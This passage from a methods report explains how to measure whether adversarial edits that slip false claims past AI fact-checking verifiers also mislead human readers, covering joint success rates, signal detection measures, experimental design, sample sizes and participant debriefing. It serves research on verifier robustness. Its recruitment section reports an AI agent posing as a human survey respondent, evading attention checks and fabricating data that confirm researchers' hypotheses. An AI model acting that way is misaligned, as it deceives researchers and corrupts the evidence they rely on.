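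### Three uses of human judgement

Most often, researchers use human judgement as a condition that an edit must meet. For example, raters check that the edited claim still makes the original false statement. Liu and colleagues also want edited claims to stay fluent, so that a wrong verdict reflects poor reasoning rather than just sensitivity to noise. These conditions favour careful edits but don't test whether people believe the claim. "Tipper Gore was created in 1048" can meet them, although hardly anyone would believe it. They can also exclude edits that matter, because a claim full of typos fails a strict fluency test even though typos disrupt many verifiers and readers may forgive them.

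Researchers can also compare people's answers with the model's, as Kleinberg and colleagues did when they tested rewritten lies on both readers and a classifier. The comparison reveals edits that exploit a weakness peculiar to the model. It also shows whether the task is possible, since it makes little sense to fault a verifier for a claim that informed people get wrong too. But a measure based on the gap between people and the model can miss edits that fool both. If an edit lowers the accuracy of both the verifier and the readers to 40 per cent, the comparison shows no difference, although this is the worst result for the public.

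Finally, researchers can treat readers' false beliefs as the harm. Readers see only the edited claim and say whether they think it is true. An attack's score then depends only on whether it misleads people, so a persuasive false claim scores highly even if the verifier always catches it. A verifier's failure on an absurd claim adds nothing to the score, though the same weakness might let a plausible false claim through.

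One person cannot do all three jobs, because a rater who has seen the original can no longer react like an ordinary reader.

### A joint measure

Researchers had no standard way to combine these judgements by late 2026. Liu and colleagues found in a 2025 survey that even tests of the model alone lacked a universal benchmark with agreed models, metrics and limits on the size of an edit. Newer research has mainly expanded the tests of models. For example, *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) scores the quality of a verifier's reasoning as well as its labels. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, 2023) offers a validated test of how well people tell true news from false, but it measures differences between people, not the effect of an edit.

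The parts of a joint measure therefore exist, and the invented figures below show how they could fit together. Nobody has validated the combination.

| Step | Claims | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that the verifier caught before editing | 1,000 | Verifier |
| Edited claims that pass as true | 600 | Verifier |
| Edited claims that pass and still make the original false statement | 360 | Raters who see both versions |
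| Those 360 claims × the 40% of readers who believe them | 144 | Readers who see only the edited version |

The attack success rate is 60 per cent, the validity-aware rate is 36 per cent, and the joint rate is 14.4 per cent, or 144 per 1,000. This doesn't mean that everyone believes 144 of the claims and nobody believes the rest. It means that if one randomly chosen reader saw each claim, about 144 of those readers would believe a falsehood that the edit had got past the verifier. In general:

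joint rate = (sum of the shares of readers who believe each valid success) ÷ (false claims caught before editing)

Researchers have to measure how often readers believe the valid successes specifically, because these may be easier or harder to believe than the other edited claims. If readers believed 40 per cent of all the edited claims but only 25 per cent of the valid successes, the correct figure would be 360 × 0.25, or 90 per 1,000. Using the overall average would give 144 per 1,000, which is 60 per cent too high.

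The joint measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. If a gentler attack gets only 400 of 1,000 claims past the verifier, but 390 of those keep their meaning and 44 per cent of readers believe them, it scores 172 per 1,000. Its ordinary success rate is a third lower than that of the attack in the table, but it misleads more people.

### Compared with what?

A joint rate of 144 per 1,000 does not show that the edits made the claims more believable. If 45 per cent of readers believed the same 360 claims in their original wording, the originals would have produced 162 false beliefs per 1,000. In that case, the edits would have lowered belief by 5 percentage points, resulting in 18 fewer false beliefs per 1,000.

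As in the earlier example of a missing warning, the attacker may still come out ahead. If the platform removes every claim that the verifier catches, nobody there sees the originals, and all 144 false beliefs are a gain for the attacker. If it only adds a warning, the gain depends on how many people believe the original despite the warning:

attacker's gain = valid successes × (belief in the edited claim without a warning − belief in the original with a warning)

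If 30 per cent of readers believe the labelled originals, the attacker gains 360 × (0.40 − 0.30), or 36 believers per 1,000. If the warnings barely work and 42 per cent still believe the originals, the attacker loses about 7 believers per 1,000 by editing. A study therefore needs to compare the edited version with both the unlabelled original, to isolate the effect of the wording, and the original as the platform would have shown it.

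The score also depends on the claims and the readers. The same verifier would look more robust in a test full of claims that everyone knows to be false, so a comparison between verifiers is fair only if it uses the same claims and similar readers.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

The joint measure covers only false claims. If belief in them falls after editing, readers may have become better at recognising falsehoods, or the new wording may make any claim look dubious. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only if readers also judge true claims. Even then, counting correct answers isn't enough. *News Consumption and Misinformation Recognition* (2026) points out that two people can have the same score although one believes everything and the other believes nothing. With equal numbers of true and false claims, both would get half of them right.

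Signal detection theory separates the two explanations. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to tell real signals from noise. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues apply it to news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*. In their account, a reader forms an impression of how true each item seems and calls the item true if that impression exceeds a personal threshold. True items tend to seem truer than false ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some mistakes are unavoidable.

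Discernment, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of true and false items. Response bias, written c, is the position of the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

H is the share of true claims that readers call true, and F is the share of false claims that they call true. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50 per cent becomes 0, and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that readers cannot tell true from false. Readers lean towards answering "true" when c is negative and "false" when it is positive.

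In another invented example, an attacker's software rewrites both true and false claims in the same style.

| | Original claims | Edited claims |
|---|---|---|
| True claims called true (H) | 70% | 60% |
| False claims called true (F) | 40% | 32% |
| z(H) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −0.47 |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.14 | 0.11 |

Belief in the false claims fell by 8 points because readers became more doubtful of true and false claims alike. Their discernment dropped slightly. If d′ had stayed at 0.78 and only the threshold had moved, belief in the false claims would have fallen to 31 per cent, but the poorer discernment kept it about a point higher.

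Doubt of this sort can leave people worse informed. In a feed with 900 true claims and 100 false ones, readers would believe 32 false claims instead of 40, but reject 360 true claims instead of 270.

Whether the true claims are also edited can change the conclusion. Real attackers have little reason to rewrite true claims, so a researcher might compare edited false claims with unedited true ones. If readers still accept 70 per cent of the true claims, d′ rises from 0.78 to 0.99, and the edits seem to have made readers more discerning. Both comparisons are valid, but editing both kinds of claim measures how the new wording affects readers' judgement, while editing only the false ones measures how well readers would judge claims in a feed where true claims keep their usual style. A study that reports d′ has to state which comparison it used.

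Two groups can believe false claims at similar rates but differ greatly in how well they discern true claims from false ones. In one study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted 28 per cent of the false items and 46 per cent of the true items. In another, they accepted 24 per cent of the false items and 66 per cent of the true items. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.5 in the first study and 1.1 in the second, so discernment was more than twice as high in the second study, although belief in false items was only 4 points lower.

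Earlier exposure to a claim can also affect both measures. Batailler and colleagues reanalysed two studies in which people had already seen some of the headlines they were judging. Earlier exposure made people more willing to call any headline true and worse at telling true headlines from false ones, although the second effect was significant only in one study and in the combined data. An attacker who posts many versions of a claim might benefit in both ways.

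### People and models on one scale

The same two numbers can describe a model, so they are useful when people act as a second judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SYNCRED-BENCH*, asked people and models to pick out AI-made images of notices, receipts, news pages and similar documents from a set that included real ones. Because this task didn't involve judging whether a claim was true, H here is the share of AI images flagged and F is the share of real images flagged. The last two columns are calculated from their published rates.

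| Judge | AI images flagged | Real images flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 63.0% | 27.0% | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 2.26 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 0.78 | 1.59 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 86.3% | 79.6% | 0.27 | −0.96 |

Llama caught the most AI images of the four, but it flagged nearly everything and had the lowest d′. GPT-5.4 caught far fewer AI images than people did, mostly because it rarely flagged anything. Its discernment was only a little below theirs. None of these models was among the strongest by December 2026, so the ranking matters less than the method. An attack success rate measured on false claims alone has the same flaw as a count of caught images, because a verifier that labels every claim false would get a perfect robustness score.

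### The dispute over rating differences

Many experiments ask people to rate claims on a scale instead of answering yes or no. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend a simple measure of discernment for such data:

discernment = average rating of true claims − average rating of false claims

Guay and colleagues were responding to studies that tested warnings and training only on false news. In such a study, an intervention that makes people distrust all news looks successful. They advise researchers to analyse the difference between belief in true and false claims first, and then to look at each separately, since the same difference can come from more belief in the truth or less belief in falsehoods. The simple difference also gives equal weight to the harm of believing one false claim and the good of believing one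 true claim. They ask researchers who disagree with this weighting to choose other weights and publish them before the experiment.

Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, object that the difference in mean ratings depends on how people use the scale. They calculated the average ratings that three imaginary groups, all equally able to tell true news from false (d′ = 1), would give on a scale from 1 to 7.

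| How the group uses the scale | True news | False news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its ratings across the scale | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Is reluctant to give high ratings | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Gives mostly 1s and 7s | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

The group that preferred extreme ratings appeared more than twice as discerning as the first group. Random assignment makes it unlikely that two groups would differ this much beforehand, but an edit could change how people use the scale. If emotional wording leads people to give more 1s and 7s, the difference could grow without any change in discernment.

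Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means people are guessing, and 1 means they separate true from false claims perfectly. The AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three imaginary groups. If the impressions follow bell curves, the d′ values of 0.78 and 0.72 in the earlier example correspond to AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.69.

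AUC has another advantage when people give ratings, because calculating d′ requires turning each rating into a yes or no. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, for instance, counted any rating from six to ten as "real", so a person whose rating fell from ten to six would show no change. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* used AUC because it takes in the whole scale and doesn't assume that the impressions follow a particular distribution.

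The choice of measure has changed the conclusions of real studies. *Bad News* is an online game meant to teach players to recognise manipulative posts. In one experiment, players rated seven fake posts and two true ones before and after playing. Ratings of both kinds fell, but ratings of the fake posts fell further, so the simple difference showed an improvement. Higham and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that AUC had barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.83, while response bias had shifted clearly towards "fake".

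Researchers still disagree about how far this criticism applies to such training in general. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed seven papers on games of this kind and concluded that the games made players more sceptical without making them more discerning. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then analysed 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found better discernment with no increase in response bias. Their team included Sander van der Linden, who had helped run the *Bad News* experiment. The two teams analysed different sets of studies and used different statistical methods, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Both used signal detection theory, so the theory alone doesn't settle such questions.

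Discernment also can't replace a count of false beliefs. Readers with a d′ of 0.78 may believe 8 per cent of false claims or 40 per cent, depending on their threshold, and an attacker benefits from each false belief whatever caused it. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng propose a two-step evaluation that also suits a test of robustness. Researchers first check whether people accept more or fewer falsehoods, then use d′ and c to find out why. For edited claims, they could use the joint rate in the first step and d′ or AUC, together with c, in the second.

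Gawronski and colleagues add a third possible cause, myside bias, which is a lower threshold for accepting claims that fit the reader's own views. Averaging the joint measure across readers could hide this bias. If an edit adds a partisan phrase, 60 per cent of one party's supporters might believe the claim, but only 20 per cent of the other's. With equal numbers of each, the average is still 40 per cent, even though the attacker may have reached the people they wanted to reach.

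In one study, people distinguished true political information from false quite well when asked whether it was true, but no better than chance when asked whether they would share it. A robustness measure based on sharing could therefore give a very different result from one based on belief.

### Single readers, crowds and professionals

The joint measure uses the share of individual readers who believe each claim. Researchers could instead average many readers' ratings and treat the average as one judgement. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* describes the classic example supporting this approach, in which visitors to a country fair guessed an ox's weight and their average was off by only a pound.

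In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary readers' ratings with those of professional fact-checkers on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. 1,128 Americans each rated 20 articles from the headline and opening, while three professionals researched every article in detail. The correlation between two professionals' ratings averaged 0.62. When readers could see the publisher's name, the average rating of eight readers, balanced between political parties, had a correlation of 0.58 with the professionals' average, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 readers, the correlation was 0.66.

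This comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three professionals' judgements is less noisy than one professional's. If every pair of professionals agreed equally well, we would expect a fourth professional's judgements to have a correlation of about 0.72 with the average of the first three. The crowd of 22 still came close to that, without doing any research.

Such results make crowds attractive as a cheap second judge alongside the model. But averaging cancels only errors that differ from reader to reader, and an adversarial edit may push most readers in the same direction. Allen and colleagues did not test edited articles.

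Harm is also better measured by the share of individual readers who believe a claim than by a crowd's majority verdict, because people usually read posts alone. If each of 25 readers independently has a 40 per cent chance of believing a claim, a majority will believe it only about 15 per cent of the time. For the 360 valid successes, majority voting would then give a score of about 55 per 1,000, while the individual share gives 144. If the chance rises to 60 per cent, the majority believes the claim about 85 per cent of the time, and voting exaggerates the harm. The crowd's verdict matters where a platform acts on it, as X does when enough raters find a Community Note helpful.

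Professionals are best placed to decide whether a claim is false. If ordinary readers set the correct answer, an edit that misled most of them would cause a false claim to be labelled true, and the score would not include the harm.

### When the experts disagree

Even professional fact-checkers often disagree. The three that Allen and colleagues hired could label each article true, misleading, false or impossible to tell. All three chose the same label for 49.3 per cent of the articles, two agreed for 42.0 per cent, and all three differed for 8.7 per cent. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.38. The correlation between their ratings was lower for political articles (0.56) than for others (0.69).

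Much of this disagreement may be about degree. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared how *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact rated statements by Donald Trump. The two agreed only moderately on how deceptive a statement was, but almost completely on whether it was basically true or false. However, these statements were already under suspicion, and agreement is easier when nearly everything in the sample is false. Still, a robustness test could reduce disagreement by asking experts whether a claim is basically true or false instead of how deceptive it is.

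Disagreement among the professionals who label the articles limits how well anyone can score on such a test. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, a crowd of 26 readers who could see the publisher had an overall AUC of 0.86 for separating articles that most professionals called true from the rest. The AUC was at least 0.90 for articles on which the professionals were unanimous, but between 0.74 and 0.78 for those on which they were not. The lower AUC does not necessarily mean that the crowd judged those articles badly, because a different set of professionals might have labelled them differently. A verifier tested on the same articles would face the same limit.

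Raters can also disagree about which edits keep a claim's meaning, and this affects the joint measure. In the 2024 CheckThat! competition, agreement on that question was only moderate. Suppose that, of the 600 edited claims that passed the verifier, both raters accept 300 and at least one accepts 420. If readers believe 40 per cent of the claims in either group, the joint rate is 120 per 1,000 when both raters must accept a claim and 168 when one is enough. Reporting only the midpoint, 144, would hide that range, and a difference of 10 or 20 per 1,000 between two verifiers could depend entirely on the choice of raters.

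Dropping every disputed claim would narrow the range but make the test less realistic, because ambiguous claims are common in politics and attackers can make claims vaguer on purpose. Researchers could instead report results for disputed and undisputed claims separately, and have experts label both the original and edited versions. If the experts agree on the originals but not on the edits, the edits have probably made the claims less clear.

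## How should a study with human readers be run?

Leite and colleagues tested persuasive rewrites on verifiers but not on readers. A study with readers would test whether a rewrite that gets a false claim past a verifier also changes how many people believe the claim. This section uses a hypothetical study to show the choices involved, from picking the claims to debriefing the readers. Its figures are illustrative unless they come from a named experiment.

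### Choosing the claims

The researchers start with false claims that the verifier labelled correctly, and rewrite all of them. They then show readers 50 rewrites chosen at random from those that fooled the verifier and 50 from those that did not. Both groups are needed because if 45 per cent of readers believed the rewrites that fooled the verifier, and 45 per cent also believed the others, fooling the verifier would have nothing to do with misleading people. In both groups, raters who see the original claim confirm that the rewrite still makes the same false statement.

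Selecting claims at random keeps the researchers' preferences out of the set. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation* that the choice of items can strongly affect a study's outcome and is easily biased by the researchers. They recommend a pretest, and ran one on 224 true and false headlines. In a study of adversarial edits, a separate group would rate the original claims to identify those that hardly anyone believes, such as "Tipper Gore was created in 1048". Leaving these out makes the study more sensitive, but the results then apply only to plausible claims.

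The study also needs true claims. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that a message about judging cancer news made people more sceptical of accurate as well as inaccurate news. The simplest way to get suitable true claims is to correct the wrong detail in each false one, so that both versions have the same subject and style.

### Three versions of each claim

Each claim appears in its original wording, as a neutral paraphrase and as an adversarial edit. In this example, the bridge really opened in 1975, and the adversarial edit uses an appeal to popularity.

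| Version | False claim | True claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The bridge opened in 1990. | The bridge opened in 1975. |
| Neutral paraphrase | The bridge first carried traffic in 1990. | The bridge first carried traffic in 1975. |
| Adversarial edit | Everyone still celebrates the day in 1990 when the bridge opened. | Everyone still celebrates the day in 1975 when the bridge opened. |

Comparing the adversarial edits with ordinary paraphrases of the same false claims separates the effect of the attack from the effect of rewriting. Suppose that 40 per cent of readers believe the original claims, 43 per cent believe the paraphrases and 45 per cent believe the edits. Rewriting alone then accounts for three of the five percentage points and the attack for two. The same language model should write the paraphrases and the edits, but it should have no information about the verifier when it paraphrases.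 The researchers should keep the paraphrases that fool the verifier anyway, because removing them would leave only wordings that the verifier classifies correctly.

The true claims go through the same rewriting, which avoids a weakness of the experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues, who polished only the lies.

Each reader sees only one of the six texts about the bridge. Someone who saw both dates would know that one was wrong, and someone who saw the same false date twice might believe it more. Software gives each reader 24 of the 100 subjects, four in each of the six forms, and rotates the forms so that every text gets about the same number of readers.

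Half of these claims are false, a much higher share than people normally see. The cancer study showed participants two accurate headlines for every inaccurate one to better match real news. Researchers can do the same by adding ordinary true claims, though this makes the questionnaire longer.

### Conditions that change the answer

Readers who can look things up may answer differently, and not always more accurately. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues showed 3,006 Americans news articles less than two days old and encouraged half of the participants to search online. Searching made people 5.7 percentage points more likely to call a false or misleading article true. In a second experiment, people rated an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6 per cent changed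 their answer to true, while 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false.

Aslett and colleagues link the effect to low-quality search results. An article's distinctive phrases can lead people to other pages that repeat the same story. An adversarial edit changes the words a reader might search for, so it could reduce or worsen this problem. Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching, and the average rating for content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In the example study, researchers ask the main group not to search and give a second group a search engine. A third group could see the verifier's evidence, which would test whether readers can correct a wrong verdict.

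A time limit makes the task more like scrolling through a feed, but it also makes readers miss errors they could otherwise catch. Without one, participants may read more carefully than they would at home. The main group can work at its own pace while the software records how long each answer takes, and a separate group can have a few seconds per claim.

Prior knowledge is harder to handle. Asking people beforehand when the bridge opened would draw their attention to the date. Asking afterwards and excluding those who say they already knew can distort the comparison, because the wording they read may affect whether they think they knew. It is better to test a separate group on the facts, then check whether the edit has a smaller effect when the fact is well known.

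The layout also gives readers information. The cancer study presented its headlines as Facebook posts, with a photograph and the source's web address. This is realistic, but readers may judge the source instead of the sentence. If a study shows a source, it has to show the same one with every version of a claim.

Researchers can tell readers at the start that some claims are false, but should not say that software may have altered some texts, because that warning would make readers look for odd phrases. For the same reason, readers judge all 24 claims before they see some of them again and say whether they think someone has altered the text. The repeated claims include originals, to measure how often readers suspect unaltered text.

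Readers who are asked whether they would share a claim should be in a separate group from those who are asked whether it is accurate. In Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues' *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment* (2023), 3,157 Americans answered questions about accuracy, sharing or both. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, people were 35 per cent worse at telling true headlines from false ones if they first said whether they would share each one. They were 18 per cent worse when the sharing question came second, probably because they were already thinking about sharing when they reached the next headline.

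Belief questions seem less sensitive to wording than sharing questions, which is another reason to make belief the main outcome. *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* compared asking people to consider "stories" with asking them to respond to "claims" to the best of their knowledge. The second wording improved discernment in sharing decisions but had no detectable effect on discernment in accuracy judgments.

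### The statistical model

A mixed-effects model estimates the effect of an edit while allowing for differences between readers and between claims. For the comparison of edits with paraphrases, it is:

z(chance that a reader calls a claim true) = β₀ + β₁ × true + β₂ × edited + β₃ × (true × edited) + reader + claim

Here "true" is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and "edited" is 1 for an adversarial edit and 0 for a paraphrase. The function z is the same as in the formula for d′. Similar terms compare the paraphrases with the originals.

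Suppose editing lowers acceptance of true claims from 70 to 60 per cent and of false claims from 40 to 32 per cent, as in the earlier example. The model then gives these values, leaving aside the reader and claim terms.

| Coefficient | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −0.25 | 40% of readers believe the false paraphrases |
| β₁ | 0.78 | Discernment (d′) for paraphrases |
| β₂ | −0.21 | Editing lowers belief in false claims to 32% |
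| β₃ | −0.06 | Editing lowers discernment to 0.72 |

β₃, the interaction, is the change in discernment. Here it is slightly negative because, on the z scale, belief in true claims fell a little more than belief in false ones. If β₂ were negative and β₃ clearly positive, the edit would have made readers better at telling true from false.

The size of an interaction is easy to misread. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* combined experiments in which some people were reminded about accuracy before saying what they would share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reminder lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.034 and raised it for true headlines by a negligible 0.004. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 0.038. The paper reports it as a 71.7 per cent increase in discernment, a large percentage because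 discernment without the reminder was only 0.053.

The "reader" term accounts for people who believe nearly everything or nearly nothing, and the "claim" term accounts for differences in plausibility. The model should also let the effect of editing vary between readers and between claims. Otherwise, it would treat 2,000 judgements of the same 20 claims as 2,000 separate tests of the attack, and the result would look far more certain than it is.

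### How many readers and how many claims?

Suppose 40 per cent of readers believe the false paraphrases and 45 per cent the edits. The number of independent judgements needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80 per cent. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.45, n is about 1,530.

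Judgements by the same reader are not independent. If one group of readers judges only edits and another only paraphrases, researchers have to multiply the number of judgements per group, n, by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of judgements per reader and r is the correlation between them. With 20 judgements per reader and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 2,980 judgements, or 150 readers. If every reader judges both versions, as in the example study, a reader's general leaning affects both and largely cancels out, so about 1,530 judgements per version are enough.

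This still leaves out differences between claims. An edit may raise belief in one claim by 15 points and lower it in another by 5. If the effect averages 5 points with a standard deviation of 10 between claims, the number of false claims matters a great deal. The table is for a study in which each reader judges four false claims in each version.

| False claims in the study | Judgements needed per version | Readers needed |
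|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 40 | 7,100 | 1,780 |
| 60 | 3,200 | 800 |
| 100 | 2,200 | 560 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 450 |

With 20 claims, the average effect depends so much on which claims the researchers happened to pick that adding readers cannot compensate. The standard deviation of 10 points is a guess, but a large spread is realistic. In Phillips and colleagues' experiments on emotional wording, the effect varied between claims by more than its average size.

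With 100 false claims and 560 readers, the study can detect a five-point change in belief in false claims, but its other comparisons are less precise. It has 80 per cent power to detect a difference between editing's effects on belief in true and false claims only if that difference is at least about 7 points. Comparing the edits that fooled the verifier with those that failed requires a difference of about 10 points for the same power, because each group has only 50 claims. If that comparison is the main question, the study needs many more claims.

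### Showing that an edit has no effect

A small study can miss a real effect, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that an edit is harmless to readers. To support a claim of "no effect", researchers use an equivalence test, in which they first choose the smallest change that would matter and then check whether the data rule out any change that large or larger. In its usual form, the test succeeds if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval contains only changes smaller than that, in either direction.

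Five points is a reasonable limit on how much less believable an edit can make a claim. In the 2017 experiment on Facebook-style warnings, a "Disputed" label lowered belief in false headlines by 10 points. An edit that escaped such a label but made the claim 5 points less believable would lose half of the attacker's gain. Researchers should publish the limit before collecting data so that they can't choose one to suit the result.

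| Judgements per version | Observed difference | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,530 | 1 point | −1.9 to 3.9 | Any effect is smaller than 5 points |
| 1,530 | 3 points | 0.1 to 5.9 | Undecided |
| 200 | 0 points | −8.1 to 8.1 | Undecided |

These intervals treat the judgements as independent and ignore variation between claims. The three-point difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level, but this is not evidence that the edit has no effect. The study with 200 judgements per version could not pass the test even if it found no difference. Each version needs about 1,640 judgements for an 80 per cent chance of passing when the edit has no effect.

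Many studies of edited text collect three ratings per item. If one of three readers believes a claim, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all readers who would believe it runs from about 1 to 91 per cent. Estimating that share to within 10 points takes about 92 readers. Three ratings on each of 500 claims can give a useful average but are too few to identify the most dangerous edits. If every claim had a true belief rate of 40 per cent, about 32 of the 500 would convince all three of their readers by chance.

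### Recruiting people, and only people

Most studies of this kind recruit through websites that pay people to answer surveys. Some respondents click through without reading, and some may be bots. Both tend to make an edit's effect look smaller. If 10 per cent of the answers come from respondents whom the wording does not affect, a five-point effect shrinks to 4.5 points, and the study needs about 23 per cent more readers to detect it as reliably. If the share is 40 per cent, a six-point effect shrinks to 3.6 points, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the edit makes no important difference.

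Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, no longer show that a respondent is human. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent on OpenAI's o4-mini that answered surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention-check trials. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. In copies of two political science experiments, it could usually guess the researchers' hypothesis and could produce data that confirmed it. Agents have improved since then, but to do the same in the example study, an agent would also have to work out which claims had been edited, without seeing the originals.

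An agent that can complete a survey can't necessarily do so in large numbers. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that Westwood's agent completed only the surveys its owner gave it. Running an agent on a commercial panel also requires an account that has a believable history and passes the company's checks. One of the five authors works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

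Measurements from 2026 disagree about how common AI agents are among online survey respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, but 1 per cent or fewer on the other platforms. The flagged answers looked more like the work of traditional bots than of language models. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person.

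The gap may be partly due to the studies using different tests. A person who copies answers from a chatbot could fail a test for AI without being an AI agent. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also reports that Prolific funded the study with the lower figures, which used participants with high approval ratings and a detection tool that outside researchers cannot examine. Mechanical Turk did badly in both studies, so the choice of platform matters whichever estimate is more accurate.

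Participants who answer with a chatbot's help are a separate problem. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in mid-2025. They judged from keystrokes, pasting and other signs that fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific had used AI for a written answer, compared with over 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm this with certainty. In the example study, the main answer is a click, so readers have little to gain from AI-written prose. But if a reader pastes the claim into a chatbot and repeats its verdict, that answer tests another verifier instead of a human reader.

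Asking participants not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use in the Prolific group that received this request, though use was already low on Prolific. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk lowered answer quality. Recording pastes and switches between browser tabs is less intrusive, but it requires consent and doesn't prove that someone used AI. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a pilot in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but only some of their answers were obviously machine-written.

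Software that looks for AI-written text is a weak defence against AI agents. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that such detectors did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole person. Combining several traces of behaviour worked better, but prompts designed to hide an individual trace could succeed.

Careless participants may still harm the data more than software does. In the ten-platform study, differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more than agents or AI help. The psychologist Justin Sulik, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, expects 5 to 10 per cent of online data to be junk and blames long, dull, badly paid surveys for some of it. He adds that attentive people have lapses, so one failed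 check is weak grounds for excluding someone. The checks should come before the first claim, because otherwise an annoying edit could affect who fails, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

No single check is reliable enough, so the researchers should analyse the results with and without suspicious respondents. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* recommends such analyses and rates supervised settings as lower risk. Repeating part of the study in person would show whether the online answers are badly distorted, although a small group could not confirm a five-point effect.

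### Consent and debriefing

Showing people falsehoods can leave them misinformed. The Loop's *Against misinformation as method in political science* argues that it also undermines consent, because participants who knew about the falsehoods might refuse to take part, and researchers hide them for that reason. This objection has less force here because readers are judging whether claims are true, so researchers can state on the consent form that some are false and that they will explain the study's full purpose afterwards. At the debriefing, they can tell people about the edits and then let them withdraw their answers.

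Researchers usually correct the falsehoods in a debriefing at the end, but a general statement may not be enough. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, repeated an experiment on vaccine misinformation. Reading the misinformation raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 points, and people who received a standard debriefing before they answered were still 8.4 points more hesitant than people who had not read the misinformation. The 5.9-point reduction from debriefing was not statistically significant, but its standard error was 3.6 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no benefit to removing most of the harm. Standard debriefings worked more consistently for non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in each hemisphere.

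Clayton and colleagues then gave people a detailed fact-check right after the main questions, and made them click "I affirm" beside a statement that they had seen false information. This improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Some people may have given the accurate answer only because they had just affirmed it. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* tested 896 participants and also found that only a debriefing with specific fact-checks reduced belief in false news. A general debriefing slightly reduced belief in true news, so the example study should also tell readers which claims were true.

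Corrections fade but do not disappear. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* measured belief in false claims immediately and after a delay.

| What people had seen | Belief immediately | Belief after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The claim and a fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |

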